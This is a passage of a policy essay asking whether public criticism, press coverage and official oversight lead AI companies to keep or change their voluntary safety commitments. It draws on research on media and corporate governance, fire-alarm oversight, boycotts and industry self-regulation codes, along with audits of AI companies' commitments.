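Public writing may deter companies from breaking their commitments. A manager who expects reporters to compare a new model's safety report with the company's framework may decide to follow the framework, and compliance rarely gets reported. If this happens often, public writing enforces existing documents far more than a list of disputes suggests, but there is little direct evidence of how often it does.

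The best evidence from another setting comes from Russia between 1999 and 2002. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008) studied corporate governance violations, meaning abuses by the people who control a company at other investors' expense. They found that coverage in the British and American press made a company more likely to reverse a violation.

Newspapers might prefer to cover violations that are already being reversed, so a simple correlation between coverage and reversals would not prove much about the effect of coverage. The economists therefore looked at Hermitage, an investment fund that lobbied journalists to expose abuses. The fund's holdings at the start of the period helped predict which violations the press would cover, and the fund had chosen them before it could know how each dispute would go. Press coverage still had an effect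 when the economists used only the variation in coverage that these holdings explained.

This method assumes that the fund's ownership influenced the outcome only through the press. That assumption is open to doubt, because a shareholder can also sue or complain to officials. The method is still much stronger than comparing dates, which is the main method available for the AI cases.

Dyck and colleagues concluded that the fund's strategy worked partly by harming companies' reputations abroad and partly by forcing regulators to act. This supports the view that publicity works partly by alerting enforcers, but not that it works only that way. The study also cannot show that publicity works mainly through enforcement, because every case in it concerned a violation. It has no comparison group of investors who used the press to ask for a right they had never had.

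### Officials and fire alarms

The political science paper *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways the US Congress can supervise federal agencies. In a "police patrol" system, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work for problems. In a "fire alarm" system, they give citizens and interest groups the means to notice violations and complain, and they step in when somebody does. Because the complainants do most of the searching, Congress may have its agencies under control even when it seems to put little effort into supervising them.

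State attorneys general supervise charities in much the same way. Delaware's attorney general, for example, opened her review of OpenAI in response to news of its plans.

*Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) points out that an agency may also behave better just because it knows someone could raise the alarm. Meta's early deletion of its rules on romantic chats with children may be a corporate example.

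Bawn is more concerned with whether officials should believe the alarm. The people who raise it have a stake in the outcome and usually hold more extreme preferences than the officials they are trying to persuade. She discusses a model by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins in which a complaint is credible if making it required a sacrifice, if the complainant would suffer for lying, or if the official knows that they both want the same thing.

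Several of OpenAI's critics met one of these conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo had been willing to lose his equity, and Vox had a reputation to protect. Elon Musk had much less credibility because he owned a competitor.

Quoting a document solves much of the credibility problem. An official can check a certificate of incorporation in minutes without trusting the person who sent it. The enforcement claim and the alerting view support each other here, because an earlier text makes an alarm easier to verify. But the company's conduct has to be public too, and Not For Private Gain was written without inside knowledge of how OpenAI's directors made safety decisions.

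Raising an alarm also has no effect unless someone has the power to respond. Congress can rewrite an agency's powers if it dislikes what it hears, but no official could make Google restore its pledge on weapons.

### Pressure through reputation

Companies sometimes give way even when no official is involved, and research on consumer boycotts helps explain why. Brayden King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, argued that boycotts threaten a company's resources, including its reputation, through media attention. He examined boycotts that five American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005, all of them against large listed companies.

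Of the 144 firms in the sample, 53 (37%) conceded, according to a research summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Boycotts with a lot of media coverage were more likely to succeed, and firms already struggling with their public image were more likely to take the demands seriously. Earlier falls in sales made no statistically significant difference.

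The Kellogg School of Management describes a related analysis of 133 boycotts against 177 firms. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession. A targeted firm's share price fell by half a percent on average after the announcement. If the boycott lasted, the price fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national coverage. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly listed shares during the episodes in the table, so they avoided this penalty. In May 2024, employees applied much of the pressure instead.

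Boycotters can succeed without citing a company's documents. In 2001, Toyota withdrew an advertisement after Jesse Jackson's Rainbow PUSH Coalition threatened a boycott, objecting that the ad reinforced racial stereotypes. People understood the objection without consulting any Toyota policy, just as they understood what was wrong with Meta's chatbot rules.

This kind of pressure may be getting weaker. King has suggested that, with so many campaigns competing for attention, companies might do better to "wait it out", according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. Google did roughly that in 2025, after changing its AI Principles. King also warns in a policy brief, *Can Citizen Campaigns and Voluntary Standards Make Business Socially Responsible?*, that companies can easily weaken what campaigners win, and that joint efforts by advocates and government work better. OpenAI's restructuring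 fits this advice best, since the critics and the attorneys general both wanted the nonprofit to keep control.

### New text and what it is worth

The exit agreements are still the clearest counterexample to the claim that public writing works mainly by enforcing existing documents, because critics wanted to remove the existing text. Anthropic's clause on safety criticism and Google's 2018 pledge are a different kind of counterexample, because each was a new rule.

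The claim is also weak wherever a company can change the standard itself. Anthropic issued four new versions of its RSP between April and July 2026, so a passage that a critic relies on might be out of date within weeks. SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening its framework. Existing text is most useful to critics when the company cannot change it alone, as with a charity's duty to use its assets for its stated purpose. A company can change its safety framework alone.

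In other industries, public criticism has often produced new rules. In a chapter on trade associations, Nash finds that environmental codes emerged in industries that the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy. American chemical companies adopted one such code, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%.

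Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. A board member of the trade association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for failing to comply.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code had reduced pollution. They used federally required emissions reports to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others in its sector, adjusting for size. Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members.

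Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms. With that control, an effect could be detected only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The study is therefore better evidence that the code did little good than that it did harm.

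The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. This may be because the code drew public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the code mostly affected firms that had not adopted it.

Responsible Care supports the new-text view of where rules come from, but not of what changes behaviour. King and Lenox suggest that a voluntary code may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who could include the press and campaign groups. On this view, criticism first gets a rule written, and then somebody has to enforce it, as happened with OpenAI's exit agreements.

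Nuclear power is a more encouraging comparison. King and Lenox cite research crediting that industry's self-regulation with reducing the risk of accidents, and they note that a federal regulator could punish companies that ignored the industry's standards. California's attorney general now has a similar role under SB 53.

### Whether AI companies keep their commitments

If companies usually kept their voluntary commitments, critics would have little to enforce. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the US government, most of them in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company used outside testers, and gave every company a one or a zero on each.

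The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure only public evidence of compliance. Wang and colleagues used what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Most of the commitments did not require the companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. A zero might therefore mean that a company broke a commitment or that it complied without disclosing it. Outsiders cannot point out a contradiction in either case, which limits how much public writing can enforce.

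The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. They are among the companies that critics watch most closely, which fits the idea that scrutiny improves compliance. But they also have more money and safety staff than most of the others.

Similar problems affect the commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The Midas Project (2025) reported that companies had fallen short, although as a campaign group it had an interest in finding failures. xAI's first safety framework, published in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, for example. Gallagher recounts that xAI published a fuller version six months after its own deadline, so a missed deadline is not always a permanent failure.

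*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management standards. It found that some companies appeared to have weakened their commitments without explaining why. It also concluded that the frameworks were better suited to internal experiments with risk management than to accountability to outsiders. If this is right, critics who quote a framework to hold a company accountable are using it for something it was not well designed to do.

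The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of compliance are still limited. Most of the frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standardised external audit exists. It is therefore too early to say how often companies follow their frameworks, and a short list of known breaches is not enough to estimate this.

### Whether criticism discourages firm promises

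If critics punish broken promises, companies may respond by promising less. A simple model shows when this is likely. Let *B* be the trust a company gains from a firm promise, *V* the criticism it would suffer for making only a vague one, *p* the chance that it will later want to break the firm promise, and *C* the damage if it does. The company gains by making the firm promise when

*B* + *V* > *p* × *C*.

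Suppose *B* is 10, *V* is zero and *C* is 50. If the chance of wanting to break the promise is one in ten, the expected damage is 5, which is less than *B*, so the company should promise. If the chance is one in two, the expected damage is 25, which is more than *B*, so it should not. Louder criticism of broken promises raises *C* and makes firm promises rarer, while louder criticism of vague promises raises *V* and makes firm ones more common.

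Anthropic's record fits the model. It has kept its clause on safety criticism, which it is unlikely ever to gain much by breaking, but has withdrawn its much more burdensome promise to pause. The model is only a way of organising the evidence, though, because nobody outside a company can measure these quantities.

Fear of legal penalties seems to have had a clearer effect than fear of criticism. OpenAI, for example, described outside testing more vaguely in its SB 53 framework than in its voluntary one. Companies also had reasons to be vague before critics paid them much attention. Wang and colleagues found that the 2023 White House commitments, among the first major promises AI companies had made to a government, were often vaguely worded.

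Vagueness can also protect the worst companies. King and Lenox describe an industry code as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad performers look alike. Critics who attack only broken promises may make this worse, because a company that promised nothing specific escapes criticism while a more ambitious one gets bad press. Anthropic received much criticism for dropping a commitment that some of its competitors had never made.

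Critics can reduce this effect by publishing comparisons that mark companies down for missing or vague commitments, as the Future of Life Institute did with whistleblowing policies. Legislators can reduce it further by specifying what a framework must contain, which SB 53 does only weakly.

### Problems of inference

Thirteen cases are too few for statistical analysis, and they aren't independent. Seven involve OpenAI, Anthropic probably reviewed its own contracts because of what had happened to OpenAI, and several of the letters share many signatories. The classification also depends on judgement. If OpenAI's general values counted as an earlier text, the exit agreements would support the enforcement claim instead of counting against it.

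Successes are also better known than failures. Even the boycott research, which has a much larger sample, has this problem because it includes only boycotts that national newspapers reported. Suppose that for every firm in Brayden King's sample, activists had targeted two others in boycotts that got no coverage and won nothing. The success rate would fall from 37% to 12% (53 of 432). Open letters about AI are easy to publish, and many probably get no reply and are forgotten.

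Much of the pressure on a company is private. California was already investigating OpenAI's plans when *Not for Private Gain* appeared, but the public learned this only afterwards. Federal regulators, large investors and major customers can also make demands without announcing them. A letter published shortly before a change will look influential even if the company had already decided on the change in a confidential meeting.

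The people who know most also have reasons to shape their accounts. Campaigners need successes to show donors and supporters, and attorneys general stand for election and like to take credit. To avoid looking weak, a company may say it had already planned a change, as OpenAI did over its exit papers. To look responsive, it may thank "civic leaders". These statements are more useful when they go against the speaker's interest. For example, Anthropic acknowledged that readers had found parts of its policy unclear, though the correction did it little harm.

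Researchers could learn more from cases where criticism reached one company and not another for reasons unrelated to how likely either was to give way. PauseAI UK's 2025 letter came close to being such a case, because the group chose Google for Google DeepMind's location, not for having the worst record. If Google's reporting had then improved more than that of similar companies elsewhere, the letter would be a plausible cause. One such comparison would prove little, because Google differs from xAI in many other ways, but a dozen might be informative.

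Researchers could also test this by comparing how companies respond to similar leaks on busy and quiet news days, since unrelated events affect how much attention a leak gets. There are probably too few leaks about AI companies to do this yet.

### Records that would help

Dated drafts would settle more of these disputes than any other record. OpenAI says its staff noticed the equity clause about a month before Vox reported it, and an internal message or draft from April 2024 could show whether they planned to remove it. Board minutes could show when and why OpenAI first considered keeping the nonprofit in control. Companies rarely publish such documents voluntarily, but some become public through lawsuits.

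Once a matter is closed, an attorney general's office could publish the dates on which it first contacted the company, received complaints and proposed terms. These dates would help to separate the effect of a letter from that of an investigation already under way, and publishing them need not reveal confidential evidence. Until then, public records requests can establish a few facts, such as the existence of an investigation.

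Complete archives of company policies would make quiet changes harder to miss. *Silent Revision* (2026) is about measuring undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks. An archive is most useful if it also records changes that nobody criticised, because these show how often companies revise their policies without public pressure.

Campaign groups could help by publishing each demand in advance, with a date by which they expect an answer, and later reporting the failures alongside the successes. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for companies, such as reporting what they did to meet each commitment six months after making it. They want these reports to show whether a company changed its behaviour or was already doing what it promised.

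Self-reporting would still leave outsiders dependent on the company's word. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Auditors with access to internal records could check whether a company follows its framework when nobody is criticising it. That would show how often companies keep their promises because they expect someone to check, which is the evidence most clearly missing from the case for the enforcement claim.
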